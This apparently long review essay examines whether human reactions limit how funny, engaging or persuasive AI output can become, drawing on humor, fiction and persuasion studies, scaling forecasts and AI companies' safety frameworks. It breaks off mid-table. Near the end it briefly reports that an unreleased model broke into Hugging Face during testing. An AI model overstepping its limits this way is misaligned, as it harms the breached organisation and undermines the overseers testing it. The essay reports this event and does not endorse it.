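The party game Cards Against Humanity has the same problem. A player sees a sentence with a gap and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these picks using about 84,000 other rounds. Always choosing the card with the best record, whatever the sentence, was right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. A program that also used the wording of the sentence and the cards was right 20 per cent of the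 time. The picks it missed could depend on the player's taste or mood, or on how well a card fits the sentence, which the program may have judged badly. Each round had only one player, so the data can't show how often two players would pick the same card.

Five AI models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose the same joke as the player in only 13 to 18 per cent of rounds. They agreed with each other in 21 to 45 per cent, so they seem to share a taste that most players don't have. Four of the five chose jokes about the body far more often than people did, and all five chose fewer jokes about politics. Fettach and colleagues found no sign that the models did much better with any demographic group, but their samples were too small to reveal subtle differences.

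### AI in the caption contest

In 2024 AI was clearly behind the contest's best entrants. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write ten captions for a cartoon and compared them with the crowd's ten highest-ranked captions. Six online workers preferred Claude's set 34 per cent of the time. A former cartoon editor of the magazine preferred it 1.6 per cent of the time, and said AI captions were too wordy. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, picked Claude's set 54 per cent of the time, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that AI had caught up.

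The comparison favored the human captions, which were the best ten out of thousands, while Claude wrote only ten. It still shows that Claude had not reached a limit set by the audience, because the same people found other captions for the same cartoons funnier.

A year later, AI had become about as good as the experts at predicting which captions the crowd would like. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o more accurate descriptions of the cartoons and explanations of the jokes, which raised its accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent on pairs with a large gap in rank. Training it on 5,580 pairs from the crowd's rankings then raised its accuracy to 84.7 per cent. The average expert scored 78.0 per cent, and the best, contest creator Bob Mankoff, scored 85.3. The experts judged only 50 of the cartoons, so small differences mean little.

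Before this training, newer models had done no better than older ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 67 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58. GPT-4o, an older model, rose well above that level after training on the votes, although a roughly flat chart of accuracy by release date might have suggested a ceiling.

Telling the models whose taste to predict barely helped. Zhou and colleagues had them judge in roles that included the magazine's readers, a literature student and Mankoff, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 70 and 77 per cent across the roles. Personal details did little to help AI persuaders either. But the gain from the votes suggests that a model can learn an audience's taste from that audience's reactions, even when a description of the audience is of little use.

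GPT-4o learned the taste of the whole crowd, which helps in choosing the best single joke for a room. Choosing for one listener would require that listener's own reactions. Zhou and colleagues also tested only how well their model judges captions, although they suggest it could help others write funnier ones.

Mankoff has since worked with a team that includes Hatice Merve Vural and Aykut Erdem of Koç University. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) teach a model to reason about a cartoon in steps, starting with what doesn't fit in the scene. In *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*, which apparently describes the same project, Antipov (2026) reports that a model with 72 billion parameters beat other AI models at judging jokes. The research concerns understanding jokes rather than writing them, despite The Daily Cartoonist's headline,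 *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026).

### Better on average, worse at the top

In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) compared 150 memes (familiar pictures with new captions) by people working alone, 150 by people who could ask GPT-4o for ideas, and 150 by GPT-4o alone. Ninety-eight other people rated them. GPT-4o's memes were the funniest on average, but people working alone made most of the four funniest.

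Both results can be true if people's memes vary more in quality than GPT-4o's. Suppose people's memes average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and GPT-4o's average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a bell curve, the best of 150 memes is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. GPT-4o's best meme would then score about 6.8, and the best human meme about 7.6.

Caption experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation, because AI captions resembled each other more than human ones did. Sets of ten human captions scored about 0.75 on a measure of how much they differed in meaning, while GPT-4o's scored 0.58. The researchers also had a small model, Mistral, write extra captions and kept those that a reward model scored highest. According to an AI judge, this raised the rate at which Mistral's ten captions beat ten middling human captions from 26 to 36 per cent.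 But when another AI judge compared only the funniest caption from each set, Mistral's win rate fell from 13 to 10 per cent. The selection made Mistral's captions better overall but also more alike, and it did not improve the best one.

The human lead at the top of the meme ratings may still be luck. Each meme received only about 11 ratings, and the claim is based on four memes. If all 450 memes had been equally funny, people working alone would have made at least three of the top four by chance 11 per cent of the time.

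GPT-4o's lead on average came mainly from memes about work, and the differences for food and sport were not significant. It was also compared with ordinary online participants, not comedians. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick announcing that "the meme Turing Test has been passed", but nobody asked the raters to tell AI memes from human ones.

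The Japanese comedy game Oogiri allows a comparison with stronger human entries. Players get a prompt, such as tearing up a coupon and saying one line, and compete to give the funniest answer. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 prompts from two websites where users vote on the answers. New raters, four per answer, scored human and AI answers from 0 to 4.

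| Answer | Average funniness |
|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a serious answer | 0.98 |
| Popular human answer to a different prompt | 0.68 |

The top human answers had beaten at least nine others, and often more than a hundred, while each model had a single try. Gemini's answer was nearly as funny as an average human answer, so the top human answers may be funnier than the models' partly because they were picked from more attempts.

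More attempts help only if someone can pick out the best one, and these models were poor at that. Gemini rated answers to the wrong prompt 3.29 for funniness on average, while people rated them 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings came closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.27. Suppose Claude picked the best of 100 Gemini answers, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.70. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, a perfect judge's pick would beat the average answer by 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.75 points. Claude's pick would beat it by 27 per cent of that, or 0.47 points, and score about 2.27, still below the top human answers. Even this estimate is probably too high, because each answer had only four raters, so some of the spread in the Gemini answers' scores is noise.

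A judge trained on the website's votes, as GPT-4o was trained on the caption contest, might do much better. The obstacle in this example is the sender's limited ability to recognise its own best joke, and the audience could still laugh more.

### Leaderboards without an audience

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have begun to use AI judges to rank models at writing jokes. *HumorRank* compares nine models in pairs and converts the results into ratings. GPT-5 came first on both of the paper's prompt sets, winning 84 per cent of its comparisons. Two AI judges from different companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

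The leaderboard cannot show a limit to how funny people can find a joke, because people don't vote on it and no human-written jokes compete. Agreement between the two AI judges doesn't change this, because they may share a bias, as the models in the card game seem to.

*HumorGen* describes a model with only 7 billion parameters that ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 400 prompts. Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write jokes in six comic styles, such as the cynic and the absurdist, then trained the small model on the jokes that Llama 3.3, another AI model, chose as the best. Llama was also the main judge of the results, so the small model may have learned to write jokes that Llama rates highly. A second judge, Qwen 2.5, produced a similar ranking, but it belongs to the same family as one of the two models that wrote the training jokes. When three people checked 60 of the joke pairs,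 Llama matched their consensus on 58 per cent.

Further training on Llama's preferences brought no significant improvement. Ajayi and Mitra call this a ceiling in the quality of the data. They may be right, but a limit in the data doesn't show how much funnier a joke could get for human readers.

### What would beating the best humans look like?

The AI models whose jokes people have rated against human ones had not reached any limit on how amused people can be. In the Oogiri ratings, the best human answers scored 0.76 points above the best model's, so people could still be more amused than they were by AI.

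That finding is dated, because the newest models in the test came out in the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper by a team that entered the MWAHAHA contest for joke-writing programs, includes jokes by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In response to a headline about Europe's failure to regulate AI, Gemini joked about killer robots that have to accept cookies before they can fire. Such examples give an idea of a model's style, but comparing the model with the best comedians would require ratings of both by the same audience.

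The caption contest would be a good place for such a test. An AI could enter one unlabelled caption a week among the usual 6,000. An entry of ordinary quality would reach the top ten about once in 600 weeks. Zhou and colleagues describe Larry Wood as an eight-time winner, a much higher standard in a contest that has run about 900 times. An AI that won eight of its first fifty contests would be well beyond any human record. The size of its lead would matter too, because a caption can win every week by being only slightly funnier. If the best human captions average 1.82 and the AI's averaged 2.3, readers would clearly have been capable of a stronger reaction than human captions had produced.

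A separate test could let the AI write a different caption for each reader. If it beat the best human captions only in this test, it would have avoided the limit of having to please a whole audience with one caption, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better joke writer. A fair test would compare it with a friend who knows the reader's sense of humour, which no experiment has done yet.

If the magazine can link each vote to a reader, the existing votes could give a first estimate of how much personal captions might add. Researchers would find each reader's favourite type of caption in past contests, then check how highly that reader rates new captions of that type. Taking the highest mark each reader ever gave would exaggerate the benefit, since some high marks are accidents. If the personal choices scored 2.5 and the best shared caption 1.82, most of the apparent ceiling would come from differences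 between readers. If the personal choices scored 1.9, knowing each reader's favourite type would add little, and any large improvement would have to come from better jokes.

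## Does the appeal of art and writing keep rising with model ability?

AI has done better in tests of fiction than in tests of jokes. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (August 2026) reported on experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

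Readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). In two further experiments, 905 people read one AI story and one human story and guessed which was which. They were right 39 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. The preprint, *Bot or not*, concludes that they did no better than chance.

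The study had many readers but only six stories. If six equally good writers each wrote one story, a given three of them would take the top three places by luck one time in twenty. The result shows that readers preferred these three ChatGPT stories to these three human ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI fiction in general. Appel, Malecki and colleagues tested 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students, on 380 readers. The readers found both kinds equally entertaining but felt less absorbed in the ChatGPT stories.

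Famous authors have not clearly done better against AI than students have. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. Readers preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found a slight preference for two ChatGPT stories over one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but the study had only 20 readers.

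### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with people trained in US creative writing programmes (Master of Fine Arts, or MFA). Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which.

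In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from instructions and examples. In the second, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works before it wrote. The table shows how often readers thought the AI excerpt was better written.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | AI trained on the author's books |
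|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| General | 57% | 70% |

The figures for the first condition are calculated from the published odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The ratio of 5.42 for general readers in the second condition therefore means that they chose the AI text about 70 per cent of the time (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.30/0.70), not that they chose it five times as often as the human text.

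The extra training roughly doubled the AI's win rate among MFA-trained readers without a larger model, at a median cost of $81 per author for training and generating the text. The 27 per cent in the first condition was therefore not a ceiling on how much these readers could like AI writing, and testing ever larger models with the same instructions might not have revealed the improvement. Detection software flagged 97 per cent of the AI texts in the first condition and 3 per cent in the second. The training seems to have removed habits, such as clichés, that MFA-trained readers disliked and general readers did not mind.

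Winning this contest is easier than writing better than Atwood, because the human writers were also imitating someone else's style. And a 450-word excerpt doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot.

Expert and lay judges still differed by 12 percentage points after models were trained on authors' books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that this training reduced the gap between them from 38.7 points to 6.7, which was no longer statistically significant. But each group made only 90 comparisons in that condition, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 12 points.

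How close AI has come to the best human writing therefore depends on whose reaction counts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare. It also cites a contest in which critics ranked stories by the contemporary novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The ordinary readers' preference doesn't show that AI is near the limit of what they can enjoy, since many of them may find a 400-year-old poem hard to follow.

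The philosopher David Hume thought some judges of art should count for more than others. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who are similarly sensitive, have practice in judging art and comparing works, and are free from prejudice.

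If Hume is right, ordinary readers' ratings are only a proxy for literary quality. For a publisher who wants to sell novels, though, high ratings from those readers count as success in themselves.

### Where human work still wins

Readers have preferred human writing in some comparisons of longer stories. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human and AI scripts for episodes from six novels. They preferred the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with 7 ties, and complained most often about the AI's dialogue. The human lead was 35 percentage points, compared with between 43 and 81 points against AI scripts written without a library of learned skills. Comparing the leads is rough because the episodes differed, but it suggests that a better writer could still please these readers more.

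*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) reports an earlier test in which raters who worked in creative writing almost always preferred the human continuation of a story to one by a small AI model. The preference was so one-sided that the researchers compared only AI versions with each other in the rest of the experiment.

The gap between human and AI work is smaller in advertising. The research firm Ipsos and a team at Syracuse University tested AI advertisements against human ones. MediaPost's *Human Ads Beat AI, But Not By Much* (2026) reported in October that the human advertisements won narrowly, though the test found the AI ones "good enough". A month earlier, Greenwood's *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (2026) had also reported a preference for human advertisements.

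A near tie between AI and human work doesn't show that either has reached a limit set by the viewers. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes an image generator that researchers trained on consumers' reactions. In many cases its advertisements did at least as well as those people had made, but it was weaker when a product had to surprise viewers to get noticed. Surprise is a problem for a system that learns from past reactions, because an idea that surprised people last year may be ordinary by the time the system has learned it.

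### Successive models and the same audience

Measuring how appeal changes with scale would require the same people to judge several sizes or generations of model on the same task. None of these contests was set up that way, but *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) comes close. It collected human preferences on 2,520 pairs of clips from seven music systems. Within the MusicGen family, larger models won more often.

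Listeners judged each pair separately for sound quality and musicality, and their two choices matched only 61 per cent of the time. A larger model might therefore win by producing a cleaner recording rather than a better tune, and there is a limit to how clean a recording can be. The comparison also included only AI systems, so it shows that appeal rose with size in this family of models, but not how far they were from the best human music.

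*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) reports a larger survey, in which 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons of 6,000 songs from 12 models. The researchers published the songs, so others could have listeners compare them with songs from newer models and measure progress from a fixed starting point.

Images improved between early generations too. *Playground v2.5* (2024) reports user studies, run by the model's developers, in which people preferred its pictures to those of its predecessor and of rivals such as Midjourney 5.2. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that average aesthetic scores, as predicted by a program, rose with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Such scores could keep rising even if people had stopped noticing the improvement. Both results date from early 2024, when image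 models had more obvious faults to fix.

The longer records for writing come from creativity tests, and their results conflict. Haase and Hanel (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard tests and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, the models did better than the average person, but only 0.28 per cent of their answers reached the level of the top 10 per cent of human answers.

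*CreativityPrism* (2025) found the opposite trend, in which scores rose with model size and release date. Many of its measures give higher scores to text that differs from earlier text, which may favour newer models because they have seen more recent writing. Neither result shows whether people enjoyed the output more, because an original answer, such as an unusual use for a brick, may not give anyone much pleasure.

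### Shared and private taste

The best possible score for a picture or story also depends on how much people agree. Psychologists divide taste into a shared part and a private part that differs from person to person. In 2006 Johannes Hönekopp found that the two contribute about equally to judgments of how attractive a face is. Edward Vessel and colleagues found in 2018 that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks.

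These proportions determine how much a sender could gain by choosing a different work for each person. Suppose a sender has 100 pictures, and each person's reactions to them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *h* is the shared proportion of the variance, the expected reactions, measured from the average picture, are

*best single picture for everyone = 2.5 × √h*

*best picture for each person = 2.5*

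If people share half the variance in their reactions, as they do for faces, the best single picture scores 1.8, and choosing a picture for each person would raise the reaction by about 40 per cent. If they share only a tenth, the best single picture scores 0.8, and choosing for each person would triple the reaction. These gains are upper limits because they assume the sender knows everyone's taste perfectly.

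Readers of fiction seem to agree with each other even less than people who rate faces do. Chakrabarty and colleagues' agreement scores for writing quality imply that, in the first condition, two general readers made the same choice in about 55 per cent of pairs and two MFA-trained readers in about 77 per cent. As with the votes on jokes, some of the disagreement among general readers may come from guessing rather than taste.

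Today's models may not account for private taste. The psychologist Cameron Jones, quoted in Il Foglio, thinks they learn to resemble an average, inoffensive person who appeals to almost everyone. This works well for writing one story for a large audience. But if private taste matters as much as these figures suggest, stories written for a single reader could appeal to that reader much more.

### The effect of an AI label

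People's reactions also depend on who they think made a work. In the Villanova experiment, readers rated a story about 3 per cent higher if they believed a person had written it. The text itself had a larger effect, which favoured the AI stories. If the two effects add up, an honestly labelled AI story would still score about 3 per cent higher for quality than an honestly labelled human one.

PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 other experiments, with 27,491 participants, in which readers also gave lower ratings to text they believed was by AI. This held for both poetry and prose, and for human, alien and robot characters. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted when the researchers tried to reduce it.

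*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label among about 250 readers. On average, they rated stories 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The 0.2-point gap between the two labels had a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the result is consistent with a small penalty or none.

A lower rating may not mean that people enjoyed a story less. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI and asked what they would pay to finish it. The AI label lowered their ratings but did not change how much they would pay or how long they spent reading. So some of the drop in ratings may reflect disapproval of AI. Such disapproval is common at least in advertising, where most Americans view businesses' use of AI negatively (Ray, 2026, *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses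 Using AI in Advertising*).

A change in this attitude would look like a change in the models. Ratings of labelled AI stories would rise if the disapproval faded, even if the stories stayed the same, and could stay flat as the stories improved if the disapproval grew.

AI writing seems to do worse in the book market than in the blind tests. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a finding by Reimers and Waldfogel that books with signs of AI in a 1,000-word preview get lower ratings and sell less well than human ones. But detectors work best on careless AI writing. The software that missed 97 per cent of the specially trained texts would presumably count many good AI novels as human, which would make AI books look worse than they are. People who publish AI books may also put less work into editing them.

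Some AI books do sell well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises the same research, which examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. Books with a lot of detected AI text reached high sales ranks and displaced books without any, although none of the books with AI text disclosed it. Monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Readers' time did not, so the average new book faces more competition for it. This limits a book's access to readers however good the writing is.

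### When a style becomes familiar

A person who reads one AI story may enjoy features that become tiresome by the twentieth. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with stories by five AI models. The narrator commented on the theme in 77 per cent of AI stories and 52 per cent of human ones. Emotion was expressed through the body, as with a tight chest or shaking hands, in 81 per cent of AI stories and 38 per cent of human ones. Two AI stories picked at random therefore have a 66 per cent chance of both expressing emotion this way, compared with 14 per cent for two human stories.

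The models are also becoming more like each other. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same open-ended prompts from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measured how much the answers from different companies' models differed in meaning, with 0 indicating no difference. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on 100 requests drawn from real conversations. Readers bored with one model's style may therefore gain less by switching to another.

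In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 readers with writing backgrounds rank different endings to 25 Japanese stories. They concluded that AI reduces variation more than it raises quality. This consistency helps AI writing in an experiment where each person reads one or two stories, because few readers get a bad one. But such an experiment can't detect boredom, which takes many stories to develop, so the high ratings from Villanova may not last among people who read AI fiction every week.

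Even without boredom, ratings can stay flat if readers come to expect more, as Chatbot Arena's voters seem to have done. Suppose readers compare each new story with what was normal a year ago and give it

*rating = 5 + quality − last year's quality*

Stories improve by one point a year until year 3 and then stop.

| Year | Quality of new stories | Rating of new stories | Rating of a story from year 1 |
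|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Quality doubles between years 1 and 3 while the rating of new stories stays at 6. In year 4 the new stories are as good as those from year 3, but their rating falls because readers are now used to that quality. With an audience like this, ratings stay flat while quality rises steadily and drop when quality reaches a ceiling.

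Researchers could distinguish rising standards from boredom by showing old stories again and recruiting readers new to AI fiction. If standards have risen, experienced readers will rate the old stories lower and still prefer the new ones in a direct comparison. If they are bored with the style, they will prefer a story in a different style, even one that the newcomers think is worse.

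## How should forecasts treat abilities that human reactions define?

Suppose researchers test a series of models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the last, and measure how far a conversation with each one moves people's opinions. Let *d* be the number of tenfold increases since the first model. The effect in points might follow either of these curves:

*without a ceiling: 10.1 + 1.5 × d*

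*with a ceiling of 18: 18 − 8 × e^(−0.25 × d)*

| Tenfold increases | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 5.2 |

Over the first three steps, a thousandfold increase in computing power, the curves always differ by less than 0.4 points. In the large British conversation experiments, where each tenfold increase added a similar 1.6 points, some estimates for individual models had margins of error of about one point. That corresponds to a standard error, the typical size of the random error, of about 0.5.

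Suppose a forecaster considers the two curves equally likely and then sees results for the first four models. If there is a ceiling, results this noisy would typically raise the forecaster's probability of a ceiling from 50 per cent to only 59 per cent. A result from one more model, at *d* = 6, would practically settle the question, but that model needs a million times the computing power of the first.

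More participants would reduce the random error, but models also differ for reasons unrelated to computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, for example, were 3.5 points apart, and differences that large would easily obscure a 0.4-point gap between the curves.

This hardly matters for short-range forecasts. Someone who has data up to *d* = 2 and wants to predict the next model can use either curve. But a forecast for *d* = 8 should give both answers, 22 points and 17, because the early data don't justify choosing between them.

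### Estimating a ceiling before the curve bends

Forecasters have had the same trouble with S-shaped curves, which rise faster and faster, pass a turning point and then level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with the most common of these, the logistic curve:

*growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)*

Here *y* is the current level, *k* is the growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. When *y* is 1, the term in brackets is 0.95 for a ceiling of 20 and 0.99 for a ceiling of 100. A fivefold difference in the ceiling changes the growth by only 4 per cent, so early data are useful for estimating *k* but provide very little information about *L*. After the turning point, *L* becomes easier to estimate and *k* becomes harder.

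Other S-shaped curves make the ceiling even harder to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family in which growth is exactly exponential until the level reaches half the ceiling. Two such curves with ceilings of 20 and 100 can be identical up to a level of 10, so even perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish them. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve will get an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate will depend heavily on that assumption.

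*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar result from fitting a logistic curve to simulated data. Data from the early and middle parts of the curve were enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting level, but the range of plausible ceilings remained extremely wide.

Estimates of a ceiling also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. The review therefore advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. It also describes a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated data to tabulate how uncertain a ceiling estimate is, depending on how much of the curve the data cover. Some forecasters trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the data reach the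 curve's midpoint.

Sandberg and colleagues give examples of how wrong such predictions can be. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and so did the number of papers predicting an imminent peak. In July 2020 other researchers predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

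Persuasion may follow an S-curve as models grow, since the smallest models persuade nobody and later gains seem to slow. But the slowdown also fits a logarithmic curve, which never levels off, so it doesn't prove that persuasion is approaching a ceiling.

Forecasters also have to state what kind of persuasion they are predicting. When Bocconi University publicised the early scaling results, it said that AI may be close to the ceiling for a single political message. That could still be true, but it would have been wrong as a forecast for persuasion in general, because GPT-4o moved people's views about 50% further in conversation than with one message.

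### From proofs to people

The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is strong evidence that AI can become extremely good at tasks a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about jokes and arguments. A computer could check Claude's steps as often as necessary, while a system that writes jokes needs real audiences or a model of an audience, and a long search may find jokes that score well with the model but don't amuse people.

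The proof shows that an AI system's ability can rise enormously, but it also leaves the response function, or how much more strongly people would react to better jokes, as uncertain as before. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people could hardly laugh any harder should still think so, because the proof was equally likely whether or not that is true.

General ability could still connect the two kinds of task. A system that reasons better may work out what a listener already believes, or notice that a joke gives away its ending. AI that can do research may also find better ways to train joke writers and persuaders, for instance by building more realistic simulated audiences. These advances would help wherever the sender is the main limit, as in joke writing in 2025, when the best human answers were still funnier than AI's.

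The evidence that persuasiveness increases with scale is mixed. AI has improved enough to beat champion debaters, but among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, computing power hardly predicted persuasiveness.

Tadepalli thinks persuasion can help show whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones such as AI research. Fuzzy tasks are hard to evaluate, but for persuasion we can at least compare experiments with events in the world. The lack of any visible effect on the midterms would then be a bad sign for other fuzzy tasks. However, most voters never answered a chatbot, so the elections mainly tested chatbots' access to people. Access is less of an obstacle in AI research, because a laboratory that wants ideas from AI will read them.

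### Was Sam Altman right?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be superhuman at persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

The blog post *Slightly super persuasion will do* predicts that AI will become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, though its author suspects this could be wrong because AI is already somewhat persuasive. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over a great many people, possibly including him. He gave no date or threshold, so nobody can score that forecast.

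After a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch became less confident that superhuman persuasion would come before full automation of that research. Linch still stands by much of the earlier analysis of persuasion. A forecast about which ability comes first can therefore change because forecasters expect one of them sooner, even if their expectations for the other stay the same.

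Whether Altman was right depends on what "superhuman" means. The strictest meaning in the table below is the "critical" level for persuasion in OpenAI's first safety framework, published in 2023. At that level, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

| Meaning of "superhuman" | Evidence by late 2026 | Has AI reached it? |
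|---|---|---|
| Ranks above every human tested | Moved opinions by 13.9 points, against 9.9 for the best of 275 people | Yes, in text conversations |
| Has at least twice the effect of experts | 1.6 times the debaters' effect on opinions, about 3 times the canvassers' effect on small donations | For donations, but not for opinions |
| Has a new kind of effect, such as convincing almost anyone | 48 per cent of initial opponents supported the position after a conversation | No |

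An AI system ranks first whether it beats the best human by 1 point or by 50, so AI could be superhuman in the first sense even if the ceiling were only just above the best human. The third sense is different because no human persuader comes close to meeting it, and a receiver limit could make it permanently impossible to reach.

In the first sense, Altman's forecast has held up so far. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI had beaten champion debaters, when people were still better than AI at many other things. Whether this was "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when that arrives. If it comes in 2027, AI will have been ahead at persuasion for only about a year.

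The weak results outside the laboratory don't refute his forecast either, because he predicted what AI would be capable of, not what it would achieve in elections. But the forecast has not yet come true under Linch's broader definition of persuasion. Anyone creating a prediction market on superhuman persuasion would have to choose one of these definitions before people could sensibly bet.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

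AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

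The experiments show that persuasion can be measured. It fits the last criterion least well, because changes of opinion mostly fade and other people can argue back. But an election is hard to reverse even if voters later return to their old opinions.

Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion, which he had considered one of the best things about the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

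In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to two events. OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability, and an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither event involved persuasion, so the announcement gives little reason to expect the persuasion category to return.

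Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

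This threshold concerns harm over a series of interactions, so a limit on what one conversation can do would not keep a model below it. A model could cross it by having a moderate effect on a very large number of people.

### How total influence can keep growing

As a rough measure,

*total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts*

The unit in the table is one person moved by one point. The first row uses the reach and response rate that Wisconsin Public Radio reported for the Wisconsin texting campaign. It assumes that every reply led to a conversation as effective as those in the contests against debaters. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month in the British experiments. The chatbot's reach, engagement and effect are invented.

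| | People reached | Share who engage | Effect in points | Share left after a month | Total |
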